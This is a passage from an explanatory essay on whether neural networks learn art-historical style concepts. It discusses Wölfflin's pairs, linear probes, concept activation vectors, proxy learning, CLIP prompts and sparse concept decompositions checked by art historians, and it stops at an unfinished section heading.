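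Even if the styles do form a ring, it could have two explanations. Elgammal and colleagues attribute the closing of the loop to the linear and planar form that Renaissance and modern art share. But the theory of Garrod and colleagues suggests that extra layers can favour a circular arrangement of classes whatever the images show. When styles are arranged around a circle in order of similarity, the first and last have to be neighbours, so the Renaissance could lie next to Pop art just because they are at opposite ends of that order.

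### The charge of tautology

Wasielewski makes a more basic objection in *Computational Formalism*, arguing that WikiArt is "already more or less Wölfflin's canon". Its categories mostly follow Western art from the Early Renaissance through Impressionism to Abstract Expressionism and Pop art, the story of progressive change that early art historians told. She calls an experiment that finds this progression in such a collection "tautological".

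The alignment of paintings by date is not strictly a tautology, because it could have come out differently. The collection supplied the styles but not their chronological order, so the network could have arranged them in almost any sequence. Comparison with random orderings suggests that the order it found is unlikely to be an accident, at least for ResNet.

A weaker version of her objection is still largely convincing. Historians built the canon partly by choosing works that connect one movement to the next. A painter who worked in an academic manner in 1910 doesn't fit that sequence well and is less likely to be included. If the selection favours works that look like steps in a development, a network will also represent neighbouring styles as similar. The chronology would then be a real property of the canon, but not necessarily of all the art people made between 1400 and 2000.

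Wasielewski also notes that for Wölfflin, style depended on when an artist worked. The 2018 networks could use only form, so comparing the order in which they placed the paintings with the paintings' dates can show how closely form and time correspond in this collection, but not why styles changed.

In his 2025 review of *Computational Formalism* in the journal *Leonardo*, David Stork accepts that biased selections of images can mislead and says this criticism is often fair. But he argues that traditional scholars are even more biased, both in the works they know and in the features they choose to discuss. He adds that datasets and algorithms are often public, so other people can find and correct their flaws, which he expects to reduce bias over time.

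Stork is right that openness is an advantage, but his first point doesn't answer the objection to this experiment. If a scholar and a network both rely on the same canon, their agreement adds little evidence, however biased each would be alone. His second point helps only if someone checks. A researcher could add twentieth-century academic painters, amateur works and art from other parts of the world, then see whether the date direction still orders them by date.

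Ukiyo-e, which is already in WikiArt, is a suitable group because it is outside the Western sequence and much of it dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If the network places these flat, firmly outlined prints among Western works of the same age, it must have learned signs of date that apply across cultures. If it places them with Renaissance or modern art, the "date" direction tracks form, which happens to correlate with date in Western art.

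### Does the loop rule out subject matter?

Elgammal and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on photographs of objects might be biased toward features related to subject matter. But they take the closeness of Renaissance and modern art in the loop as proof that the representations "rule out subject matter" as a basis for telling styles apart.

Later axes may still separate these styles. If they are close only because the two ends of a circle must meet, their closeness is not evidence about which features the network uses. Even if the network ignored the difference between a Madonna and a soup can, it might still use haystacks and sailing boats to recognise Impressionism.

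Subject matter could also produce the chronological order. Painters moved from altarpieces to landscapes and city streets, and later many gave up recognisable subjects altogether. A classifier that responded only to what pictures show would put many paintings in roughly the right order. The contrast between figurative and abstract art on AlexNet's first axis is partly a difference in subject. Later work that breaks activations down into separate concepts also provides evidence that models rely on content.

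Researchers could separate the two by holding the subject constant. WikiArt labels paintings by genre as well as style, so they could measure how well the same direction correlates with date among portraits alone, then repeat this for landscapes and still lifes. Portraits still contain dated clothing and hairstyles, so still lifes are a stricter test. A correlation that stayed near 0.7 within each genre would be good evidence that the order doesn't depend mainly on what the paintings depict.

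## Directions trained to match named concepts

The straight direction that best follows date comes from choosing weights to fit the paintings' dates. Researchers can do the same for any concept they have labels for, such as painterliness or depth. They then start with the concept and look for its direction, whereas Elgammal and colleagues found their axes first and named them afterwards. Starting with the concept can recover one that is spread over many principal axes or accounts for little of the variance. However, researchers who search for a concept this way will usually find a direction that fits it, so the result needs stricter tests.

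### Linear probes

A probe is a simple model that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. For a rating, a linear probe is a weighted sum:

predicted rating = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b,

where h₁ to h₅₁₂ are a painting's activations. Training chooses the weights and the constant b to minimise the squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weights define a direction in the activation space, and the predicted rating depends only on how far along it a painting lies.

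An unpenalised probe with 512 weights, fitted to ratings of 640 paintings, would explain about 80% (512/639) of the variance in the ratings even if they were random. A probe should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on paintings it wasn't fitted to, preferably ones by other artists.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, which can represent concepts that have examples but no ratings. To find a direction for "striped", they record a layer's activations for striped images and for random ones, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. For opposed concepts, such as Wölfflin's linear and painterly, researchers can train the classifier to separate paintings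 of one kind from paintings of the other.

A simpler method than training a linear classifier is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. The two methods can give different directions. In the earlier example of properties A and B, the difference of averages gives (1, 0), the direction in which A moves a painting, while a linear classifier gives (1, −1), the direction that measures A. Positions along (1, −1) have a correlation of 1 with A, compared with 0.82 for positions along (1, 0). The difference may be small in real networks, since *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that different methods gave very similar vectors.

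Kim and colleagues also measure how a small step along the vector v would change the score zₖ for class k:

sensitivity = ∇zₖ(h) · v,

where ∇zₖ(h) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Their summary measure, the TCAV score, is the fraction of images in the class with a positive sensitivity.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose weights for Impressionism are 2 and −1, and the painterly direction, measured before the rectifier, is (0.6, 0.8). If both activations are positive, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. If only the first is negative, the rectifier blocks it and the sensitivity is −0.8. The same direction can therefore raise one painting's Impressionism score and lower another's. If researchers measured the activations after the rectifier, the sensitivity would be 0.4 for every painting, so the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

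Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and test whether the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. They also look at which images lie furthest along a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector evidently included clothing, which is common in pictures of CEOs but isn't part of what the word means.

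### Networks trained on Wölfflin ratings

The art historians' ratings from 2018 made it possible to train networks directly on Wölfflin's concepts. Cetinić (2019) did this in a Croatian-language doctoral thesis, *Računalno otkrivanje stilskih obilježja slikarskih djela*, using 765 rated paintings. Cetinić, Lipić and Grgić (2020) later presented the work in a journal article, *Learning the Principles of Art History with convolutional neural networks*.

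Cetinić started from a network that classified paintings into 27 styles with 56% accuracy. For each of Wölfflin's pairs, she replaced the style output with a single number and retrained the last three layers on 640 paintings. She used another 65 paintings to choose the settings and 60 for testing. The table gives the share of the variance in the test ratings that each model explained. The last column gives the square root of that share, the lowest correlation between predictions and ratings that could produce it.

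| Pair | Variance explained | Correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Linear/painterly | 49% | 0.70 |
| Planar/recessional | 48% | 0.69 |
| Closed/open form | 42% | 0.65 |
| Multiplicity/unity | 40% | 0.63 |
| Absolute/relative clarity | 35% | 0.59 |

These correlations are well above those of the 2018 axes, which reached at most 0.53 for planar/recessional and 0.48 for linear/painterly. Single axes therefore understate how well a network can predict the ratings. But retraining three layers allowed Cetinić's models to compute new features, so their correlations don't measure only what the finished style classifier had learned. Researchers could test whether learning styles helped by repeating the training from a network that had learned only to recognise objects.

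The test was also small. With 60 independent paintings, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.81. Cetinić split the paintings at random, so works by the same artist could be in both the training and test sets.

She then applied the models to 105,121 WikiArt paintings. Among those with dates, the average scores on all five pairs rose from the fifteenth century to the seventeenth, as Wölfflin's theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (linear) to 1 (painterly), Early Renaissance paintings averaged 0.36 and Baroque ones 0.51. The agreement with his theory is partly circular, because the models learned from art historians who were applying Wölfflin's concepts.

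Some of the finer comparisons are too close to interpret. Leonardo averaged 0.383 and Botticelli 0.389, which Cetinić relates to Wölfflin's remark that Leonardo is much more linear. The difference of 0.006 is too small to support "much more", and it could easily be due to chance, since the model's typical error on a single painting was 0.16.

The predictions also suggest that some of the five pairs overlap. Scores for linear/painterly, multiplicity/unity and absolute/relative clarity had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.78 with one another. Planar/recessional was much more distinct, and its correlations with the other four ranged from −0.09 to 0.30. This fits Gaiger's argument that the last two pairs follow from the others. But part of the overlap could come from the models, since all five started from the same network and may make similar mistakes.

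Different kinds of painting can also score high on the same concept. The paintings that scored highest for "unity" were either Impressionist works whose brushwork runs together or Color Field paintings with one flat element.

### Deriving concepts from style labels

Collecting ratings for dozens of concepts would take art historians a long time. In *Formal Analysis of Art*, Kim, Elgammal and Mazzone (2022) tried to avoid most of this work with proxy learning, which derives a painting's concepts from its relation to styles. Their list has 58 concepts, including blurred, gestural, planar, geometric and symmetry. (Diana Kim, the lead author, is not the Been Kim who introduced concept activation vectors.)

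The method assumes that each style has a typical example. The matrix G has a row for each concept and a column for each of the 20 styles, and a column lists the concept values of that style's typical example. If f_A(x) lists the concept values of painting x, and f_S(x) lists its style scores, the assumed relation is

f_A(x)ᵗG = f_S(x)ᵗ,

where ᵗ turns a column of numbers into a row. To get a style score, one multiplies each of the painting's concept values by the style's typical value and adds up the products.

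Suppose there are only two concepts and two styles, with this matrix:

| Concept | Expressionism | Abstract Expressionism |
|---|---|---|
| Gestural | 1 | 1 |
| Abstract | 0 | 1 |

If a painting has a value of 1 for gestural and 0.5 for abstract, its score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for Expressionism and 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for Abstract Expressionism. Proxy learning does the reverse, calculating the concept values from the style scores. If the scores are 1 and 1.5, gestural must be 1 and abstract must be 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

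Kim, Elgammal and Mazzone built this relation into a VGGNet. They gave its last hidden layer 58 units, one per concept, and used the values in G as fixed weights between those units and the 20 style scores. They trained the network with only style labels, but intended the fixed weights to make each unit take on the value of its concept.

The researchers estimated G in two ways. First, they used language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They trained one of these models, BERT, on about 2.4 million sentences about art. For each style, they then found the weighted sum of the 58 concept words' lists that came closest to the style name's list, and used the weights as that style's column of G. Second, they averaged art historians' judgements of three paintings per style.

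### Why correlated styles cause trouble

Related styles share many concepts, so their columns in G are similar. In the example, a typical Expressionist painting has the values (1, 0) and scores 1 for both styles, although it is labeled with only one.

Training can't fix this by learning better values for gestural, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Here the difference is (gestural + abstract) − gestural, which equals abstract. The network would learn about abstraction from the labels, but nothing about gestural brushwork.

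The researchers' remedy uses the singular value decomposition, G = UΣVᵗ. The columns of U are perpendicular to one another, as are those of V, and Σ contains the amounts of stretch along them. They replaced G with

G* = UΣ⁻²UᵗG.

In the example, the new columns are (1, −1) for Expressionism and (0, 1) for Abstract Expressionism. The typical Expressionist painting, (1, 0), now scores 1 and 0, and the typical Abstract Expressionist one, (1, 1), scores 0 and 1. Both sets of scores match the labels without any change to the paintings' concept values. The gestural concept also affects training again, because the Expressionism score is now the gestural value minus the abstract value. This version outperformed the plain one when G came from the historians' judgements.

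Twenty style scores can't determine 58 concept values, because many different sets of values fit the same scores equally well. Kim, Elgammal and Mazzone acknowledge that some of the network's 58 units may encode features that help distinguish styles but have nothing to do with the assigned concepts.

### The test with art historians

To test proxy learning, seven art historians judged whether each of the 58 concepts applied to each of 120 paintings, six from each style. Together they produced three sets of answers, and the majority answer was used for each concept and painting. The test measured AUC, the chance that a painting with the concept receives a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

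Many concepts were not learnable, with an AUC of 0.5 or less. With G from the historians, the SVD version reached an AUC of 0.92 for "flat" but only 0.58 for "monochromatic". The researchers explain that few paintings in any style are monochromatic, so the concept doesn't help to tell styles apart. Proxy learning has this basic limit because style labels contain little information about a property that is equally common in every style.

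The researchers also compared their network with other methods, including one based on PCA. This method takes the principal components of a style classifier's last hidden layer, predicts style scores from them by linear regression, and multiplies those scores by G. In the example above, a painting with scores of 0.7 for Expressionism and 0.3 for Abstract Expressionism would get 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the concept "abstract". Two paintings with the same style scores always get the same concept values, even if they look different.

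This simple method did best when G came from the historians. However, G was based on their judgements of half the test paintings. On the other 60, the PCA method performed about as well as a network trained to predict each style's typical concept values, so its lead came partly from reusing the historians' answers.

When G came from BERT, the PCA method's performance fell more than the SVD network's because errors in G went directly into its results. For example, BERT's matrix wrongly gave Expressionism a higher value for "abstract" than Cubism. The SVD network still reached an AUC of about 0.9 for "abstract", compared with 0.8 for the PCA method.

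Results for individual concepts are uncertain. Putting the paintings in random order gave an AUC of 0.35 for "muted" and 0.82 for "transparent", a concept that applied to only about six of the 120 paintings. An AUC of 0.65 for a rare concept is therefore weak evidence that a network learned it.

### Prompts and tuning in CLIP

CLIP makes it possible to look for a concept without any rated paintings, because it places images and text in the same space. Ghildyal and colleagues compared each image with two prompts, such as "Linear" and "Painterly", and calculated

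score = s₁/(s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the image's similarities to the prompts. With untuned CLIP, these scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings.

CLIP's activations may still contain the information that the prompts failed to capture. Suppose an image has two activations, and painterliness depends only on the second. If the prompts define a direction along the first, the prompt score won't correlate with painterliness, but a linear probe would measure it perfectly. CLIP learned from image captions, which may rarely use "linear" or "closed" in Wölfflin's sense.

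The higher correlations after tuning also don't show whether CLIP's original image activations encoded the concepts. Ghildyal and colleagues tuned both the image and text encoders, so CLIP may have learned new visual features. A linear probe on the original activations would test this more directly. If the probe also failed, the information would be either missing or not encoded linearly.

The tuned model, WP-CLIP, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at comparing pairs of generated images. In 100 pairs whose ratings differed by about 1.2 points on average, Gemini chose correctly 57% of the time and WP-CLIP 71%. In another 100 pairs that differed by about 2.1 points, Gemini scored 65% and WP-CLIP 91%. (For multiplicity/unity in the second set, the paper lists 17 out of 20 as 55%, but it should be 85%.) The margin of error for 100 pairs is about ten points, so Gemini's 57% could be due to chance.

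The comparison favours WP-CLIP, which was trained on ratings collected in the same way as the test ratings. The format of a question can also affect a model's score. *EduArt* (2026) tested multimodal models on art history questions and found that some scored above 94% on multiple choice but below 25% when they had to complete a text.

*M-ArtAgent* relies on untuned prompts and adds another step that can distort the concepts. It subtracts the text activations for one end of each pair from those for the other, then makes the five resulting directions perpendicular to each other, one at a time. If the first two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the first stays unchanged, but the second loses its component along the first and keeps only √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of its length. If Wölfflin's pairs overlap, the result therefore depends on the order of the pairs.

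### Does a probe measure the concept or the style?

A probe with good accuracy may have learned something other than the intended concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. The control task gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words.

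A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the one with the hidden layer. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Reducing that layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

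*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a control that suits numerical ratings. It retrains the probe on shuffled target values and calculates the error reduction, which is one minus the ratio of the error on real values to the error on shuffled ones. If a probe's average error is 0.6 points on real ratings and 1 point on shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.4.

For paintings, the most useful control would shuffle ratings only among works of the same style. This preserves each style's average rating but breaks any link between ratings and individual paintings. If a probe correlated at 0.7 with the real ratings and a control probe at 0.6 with the shuffled ones, they would explain 49% and 36% of the variance. Only the difference, about 13 percentage points, would depend on differences within styles.

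*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict whether activations taken from one point in a model's reasoning will lead to success when inserted elsewhere. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The controls therefore shuffle the labels within each position, and all 50 main probes beat them.

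Hewitt and Liang's control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its prompting method scored 74% on a control task. That score made the method look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. With paintings, too, a high control score would not necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful. A style classifier's activations contain a lot of information about style, so even a very simple probe could learn a random rating for each style.

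High selectivity doesn't rule out confounding either, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* states that it indicates a genuine encoding of the target property. If the painterly works in a collection are also darker, a probe that measured only darkness would do well on the real ratings and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. Testing the probe on dark linear paintings and bright painterly ones would show whether it measures painterliness or darkness. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where probes trained on correlated labels may learn features of writing style instead of the intended concept.

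### How stable are concept directions?

The direction also depends on the examples that researchers choose. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how concept activation vectors vary when researchers draw different random images. They proved that the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this for images, text and tables.

The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the vector is stable. The score depends only on whether each image's sensitivity is positive, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of sensitivities near zero. One run might give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores over many runs, but if the vector itself matters, they recommend using as many random images as possible in a single run.

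Adding more random images can't correct a biased choice of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that vectors for the same concept can vary with the dataset, the layer, and the concept's position in the image. A "painterly" direction based on Rembrandt and Rubens might therefore differ from one based on Monet and Renoir, partly because the first group has more dark interiors and the second more landscapes.

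The network may also have several directions for one concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that many vision models learn the same concept several times, once for each kind of setting. A style classifier could represent firm outlines differently in Renaissance portraits and Minimalist paintings. Researchers could check this by training a probe to distinguish linear from painterly style on art made before 1800 and testing it on later works, then doing the reverse.

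### Information the network may not use

Even a stable probe that passes these controls shows only that the activations contain information about a concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) stresses that a network may never use this information to make its predictions. Suppose one unit in a layer measures painterliness exactly, but its weight in every style score is zero. A probe would predict painterliness perfectly, but changing the unit's activation would not change any style prediction.

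Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's output by changing the activations and observing the result. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) combines probes with this test and with a check of whether each direction follows the concept or just the statistics of the dataset.

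## Sparse concept decompositions checked by art historians

While a probe can only find concepts that someone has labeled, sparse decomposition needs no labels. It describes each image as a sum of a few concepts from a long list. People then work out what each concept means by looking at the images where it is strongest.

Principal components need no labels either, but every painting has a score on every component, which is awkward for properties that matter only in some pictures. Crosshatching is important in an engraving but irrelevant to a Color Field painting, which is better described as lacking crosshatching than as having a position on a crosshatching axis. There can also be too few components, as when seven independent components had to represent twenty styles. A sparse decomposition can have hundreds of concepts, even more than the layer has units, because only some of them are active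 in each image.

### Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applied a method called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The activations form a matrix Z with one column per image. Semi-NMF looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

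Z ≈ UV.

Each column of U is a concept, in the form of a direction in the activation space. Each column of V lists how much of every concept one image contains. The method chooses both matrices to minimise

‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁,

where no entry of V may be negative and no column of U may be longer than 1. The first term is the total squared error. The second adds up all the amounts in V and multiplies them by a constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Without the limit on length, the method could avoid this penalty by making the concepts longer and the amounts smaller.

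An older method, non-negative matrix factorisation, requires U to be non-negative as well. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) applied it to convolutional networks, whose activations are never negative after the rectifier. The method can't reproduce negative activations, so it would not suit vision-language models or the 2018 style classifiers, whose activations Elgammal and colleagues recorded before the rectifier.

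No direct formula gives the best U and V. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which starts from random values and alternates between two steps. One step calculates the best concepts for the current amounts, and the other adjusts the amounts by multiplication, which keeps them from becoming negative.

A hypothetical layer with two units shows how the result differs from PCA. It represents equal numbers of engravings at (4, 0), forest scenes at (−2, 2) and gold-ground altarpieces at (−2, −2). The first principal axis is horizontal and accounts for 75% of the variance. Engravings score 4 on it, while forest scenes and altarpieces both score −2, so one end of the axis mixes two unrelated kinds of picture. The second axis separates those two and gives engravings a score of 0.

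Semi-NMF can use three concepts here, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). The concept amounts are then (4, 0, 0) for an engraving, (0, 2.83, 0) for a forest scene and (0, 0, 2.83) for an altarpiece, though the penalty shrinks them slightly. An engraving of a forest might lie at (2, 2), which is 4 times the first direction plus 2.83 times the second.

The penalty also selects the smallest of the infinitely many sets of amounts that fit each picture. There are infinitely many because 1.41 of the first concept and 1 of each of the other two cancel out, so adding them changes nothing.

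Non-negative amounts make concepts easier to interpret, since each concept is either absent or present to some degree. But semi-NMF has no natural way to represent opposites. A single principal axis could run from linear to painterly, whereas semi-NMF would need one concept for firm outlines and another for loose ones, and the result would not show that the two are opposites.

### Sparse autoencoders and repeatability

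A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does a similar job on a larger scale. From an image's activations x it calculates the amounts z, and from those it rebuilds the activations:

z = max(0, W(x − b) + c) and x ≈ Dz + b.

The columns of D are the concepts, and training adjusts D, W, b and c to reduce the rebuilding error while keeping most amounts at zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest amounts. Semi-NMF searches for the best amounts for each image, but an SAE computes them with one weighted sum per concept, so it is practical for hundreds of millions of image patches.

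Researchers disagree about how much to trust the concepts, because a second run often finds different ones. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on DINOv2, a later version of DINO, with 2,000 concepts each. They measured stability by running each method four times with different random seeds, matching the concepts one to one between runs, and averaging the cosines between matched directions. A TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variance in the activations but had a stability of only 0.54, while Semi-NMF explained 67.4% and had a stability of 0.93.

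Semi-NMF's stability across runs looks like a good reason to prefer it for interpretation, but part of that stability may come from having many similar concepts. When many concepts point in nearly the same direction, it is easy to find a close match in another run. The two most similar semi-NMF concepts were practically duplicates, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

Fel and colleagues proposed an SAE whose concepts have to stay close to weighted averages of real activations. It reached a stability of 0.93 while explaining 89.3% of the variance. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the improvement to starting every run from the same points. An ordinary TopK SAE with those starting points was even more stable than the new design. As with repeated LLE runs, this agreement between runs isn't evidence that the result is right.

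Results for language models are similar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the concepts in one large SAE recurred with a different seed. They recommend treating the concepts as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that the stable concepts carry most of the useful signal, and that the unstable ones still tend to span the same small subspaces from run to run. Principal components with nearly equal eigenvalues are also individually unstable but tend to span the same subspace.

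Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether concepts matched across runs have the same effect on a model's output. He removed a concept from the activations of DINOv2 or SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching concept from another run. The two changes were close for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of concepts. No pairs were close in control tests with random directions or shuffled matches.

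Part of the instability may come from the single weighted sum that SAEs use to calculate each image's concept amounts quickly. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced this sum with a separate search for each image's amounts, as in semi-NMF. Across two vision and two language models, this and some smaller changes made the concepts 17.6% more consistent between runs than in the average SAE, and the amounts 35.9% more consistent.

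Even a perfectly repeatable concept might mean nothing to a person. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common quality measures for vision SAEs, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, with a score they had checked in a user study. The score was based on whether a language model could describe a concept and then predict where it occurs. The common measures did not correlate with this score or with one another, so there is still no good substitute for asking people who know the images.

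### Cutting paintings into patches

Limpijankit and colleagues extracted concepts from two vision-language models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the older, weaker LLaVA-1.5, and asked art historians to judge the concepts. They also had the historians name styles. Unlike the 2018 networks, neither model was trained specifically to classify styles, so the researchers prompted each to choose one of five.

The study used three datasets, each with five related styles. The early modern set had 2,500 works from WikiArt, labeled Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo or Romanticism. The other two covered modern painting and architecture. On the early modern set, Qwen3's labels matched WikiArt's 71% of the time. LLaVA-1.5's matched only 39% of the time, mostly because it labeled nearly everything "Baroque" or "Romanticism". With five very different styles, the figures rose to 93% for Qwen3 and 78% for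 LLaVA-1.5.

The researchers first tried semi-NMF on whole paintings, but the concepts explained little. For a crowded Northern Renaissance scene, the method found a concept shared with other strange-looking pictures, and the model associated that concept with words such as "weird" and "frightening". So they cut each work into a grid of 16 patches, following *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which had done this to compare what different networks learn. The same scene then yielded concepts such as dense black-and-white crosshatching, and distressed figures entangled with monsters.

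The researchers had the model name the style of each patch and recorded one layer's activations as it produced the first part of the name. They then used semi-NMF to decompose the activations for 40,000 early modern patches into 128 concepts. The average patch had non-zero amounts of 29 concepts. The researchers wanted two or three per patch, so they counted a concept as active only if its amount was in the top tenth of all non-zero amounts. The small number of active concepts per patch therefore depends partly on this threshold.

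Patches make concepts easier to see, but they remove most of the composition. A sixteenth of a painting can't show whether the whole has a closed or an open form, or whether one effect dominates it. This method would therefore miss much of what Wölfflin's pairs describe, even if the model responded to it. The historians also pointed out that Realism and Romanticism differ largely in what they represent, which may be impossible to tell from a patch.

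### Linking concepts to the model's answers

To find out which concepts go with which style, the researchers trained a linear probe on each patch's 128 concept amounts. The probe predicted the style the model chose for the patch, whether or not that style was correct. On the early modern works, it matched the model's choice up to 95% of the time, with the highest accuracy at the last layer.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the activations come from when the model is producing the style's name, and in the last layers they have to contain the answer. A probe could recover it from almost any decomposition that keeps most of the information. The researchers' own tests with fewer concepts, using layer 30 of Qwen3, also suggest this.

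| Concepts | Share of activations lost | Probe accuracy with amounts | Probe accuracy with active/inactive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 89% | 59% |
| 16 | 19% | 93% | 70% |
| 32 | 12% | 94% | 74% |
| 64 | 8% | 94% | 78% |

Eight concepts were nearly as good as 128, although they lost a third of the activations. The last column gives a stronger reason to use many concepts. When the probe's only input was which concepts were active, its accuracy rose steadily with the number of concepts and reached 85% with 128.

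A control with random concepts would also help. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes using five concepts from partly random SAEs came within 3% to 8% of probes using fully trained SAEs. If random directions predicted Qwen3's answers almost as well as the 128 concepts did, the 95% would reflect the layer rather than the concepts.

The researchers also calculated the effective number of styles among the patches containing each concept, which is 1 if the patches all have the same style and 5 if the styles are evenly mixed. In layer 5 of Qwen3, the average was 3.5 when the styles came from WikiArt's labels and 3.3 when they came from the model's answers. In layer 30, it was still 3.5 with WikiArt's labels but had fallen to 2.4 with the model's answers. The concepts in layer 30 are therefore better evidence of how Qwen3 divides art into styles than of how the styles differ.

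The researchers then tested whether the patches with style-linked concepts affect the model's classification of the whole painting. For each correctly classified painting, they blurred the four patches most strongly linked to the correct style and measured the change in the log-probability of that style. For comparison, they also blurred four random patches, and four random patches that excluded the linked ones. In one Romantic seascape, the linked patches contained a ship, blue water and birds.

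Blurring the linked patches lowered the log-probability most in every setting. Blurring random patches had the next largest effect, and blurring random patches that excluded the linked ones had the smallest. This order is expected if the linked patches matter, since four random patches out of 16 include one linked patch on average. Nearly all the differences between linked and random patches were statistically significant.

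The result shows that the selected regions matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because of the named concepts. Blurring a ship destroys far more detail than blurring an empty sky, so the linked patches might matter only because they contain more detail. Comparing them with equally detailed patches would test this. Blurring also leaves broad areas of colour almost unchanged, so the test probably understates the importance of a concept such as a pastel palette.

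In a second, more specific experiment, the researchers subtracted one concept at a time from a patch's activations and compared the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. Removing concepts with larger probe weights for a style reduced that style's probability more, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between weight and effect. In a late layer, however, a direction that predicts the answer is often close to one that determines it, so this correlation doesn't establish what the concept means.

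### Do art historians recognise the concepts?

In the first expert study, three of six art historians reviewed each concept. They looked at the 24 patches that contained the most of it, wrote up to three short labels, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the patches belonged together. Of the 128 concepts, 93 (73%) received a majority score of at least 3. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.52.

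A score of 3 meant "some shared elements", an undemanding standard for patches from five related styles. Many sets of 24 random patches would probably contain several figures in dim light. Ratings of random sets would show how much of the 73% comes from the concepts.

The second study used the 50 works whose styles the historians had named. Each work came with three concepts, some linked to it by the method and some chosen at random. The historians judged whether each concept was visible in the work and how relevant it was to their own choice of style. They then saw the style the model had predicted and judged how relevant each concept was to that prediction.

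| | Top concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not visible in the work | 17% | 70% |
| Not relevant to the model's style | 29% | over 90% |

The percentages for top concepts represent 13 and 22 out of 75. The paper's conclusion gives the share of relevant concepts as 73%, but this appears to repeat the coherence figure from the first study, since the relevance data give 53 out of 75, or 71%. With so few concepts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the two-point difference matters little. Another version of the paper, with five historians and 80 top concepts, has considerably better results, with 6% not visible and 10% to 15% not relevant. The percentages evidently depend on details of the procedure.

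Random concepts are a weak baseline, because a concept that isn't in the painting can hardly be relevant to its style. But the figures also suggest that the top concepts were more relevant than random ones when both were visible. Assuming every relevant concept was also visible, historians found about 85% of the visible top concepts relevant (53 out of 62), compared with at most a third of the visible random ones. The method therefore seems to do more than identify what is in the picture.

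Some of the failures may come from the way the researchers chose the top concepts. Activations for simple patches differ from those for whole paintings, so patch concepts don't transfer directly. The researchers ran semi-NMF on whole paintings too, this time with 32 concepts, and scored each patch concept by

log(P(patch concept | image concept)/P(patch concept)).

If a patch concept appears in 30% of paintings with an image concept but in only 10% of all paintings, its score is log 3, or 1.1. The method assigns a new painting the patch concepts that score highest for its main image concept. These are typical of similar paintings, but any one of them may be missing from this painting. So when historians said that a concept wasn't visible, the error may have been in this mapping rather than in the model.

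### Labels from language models

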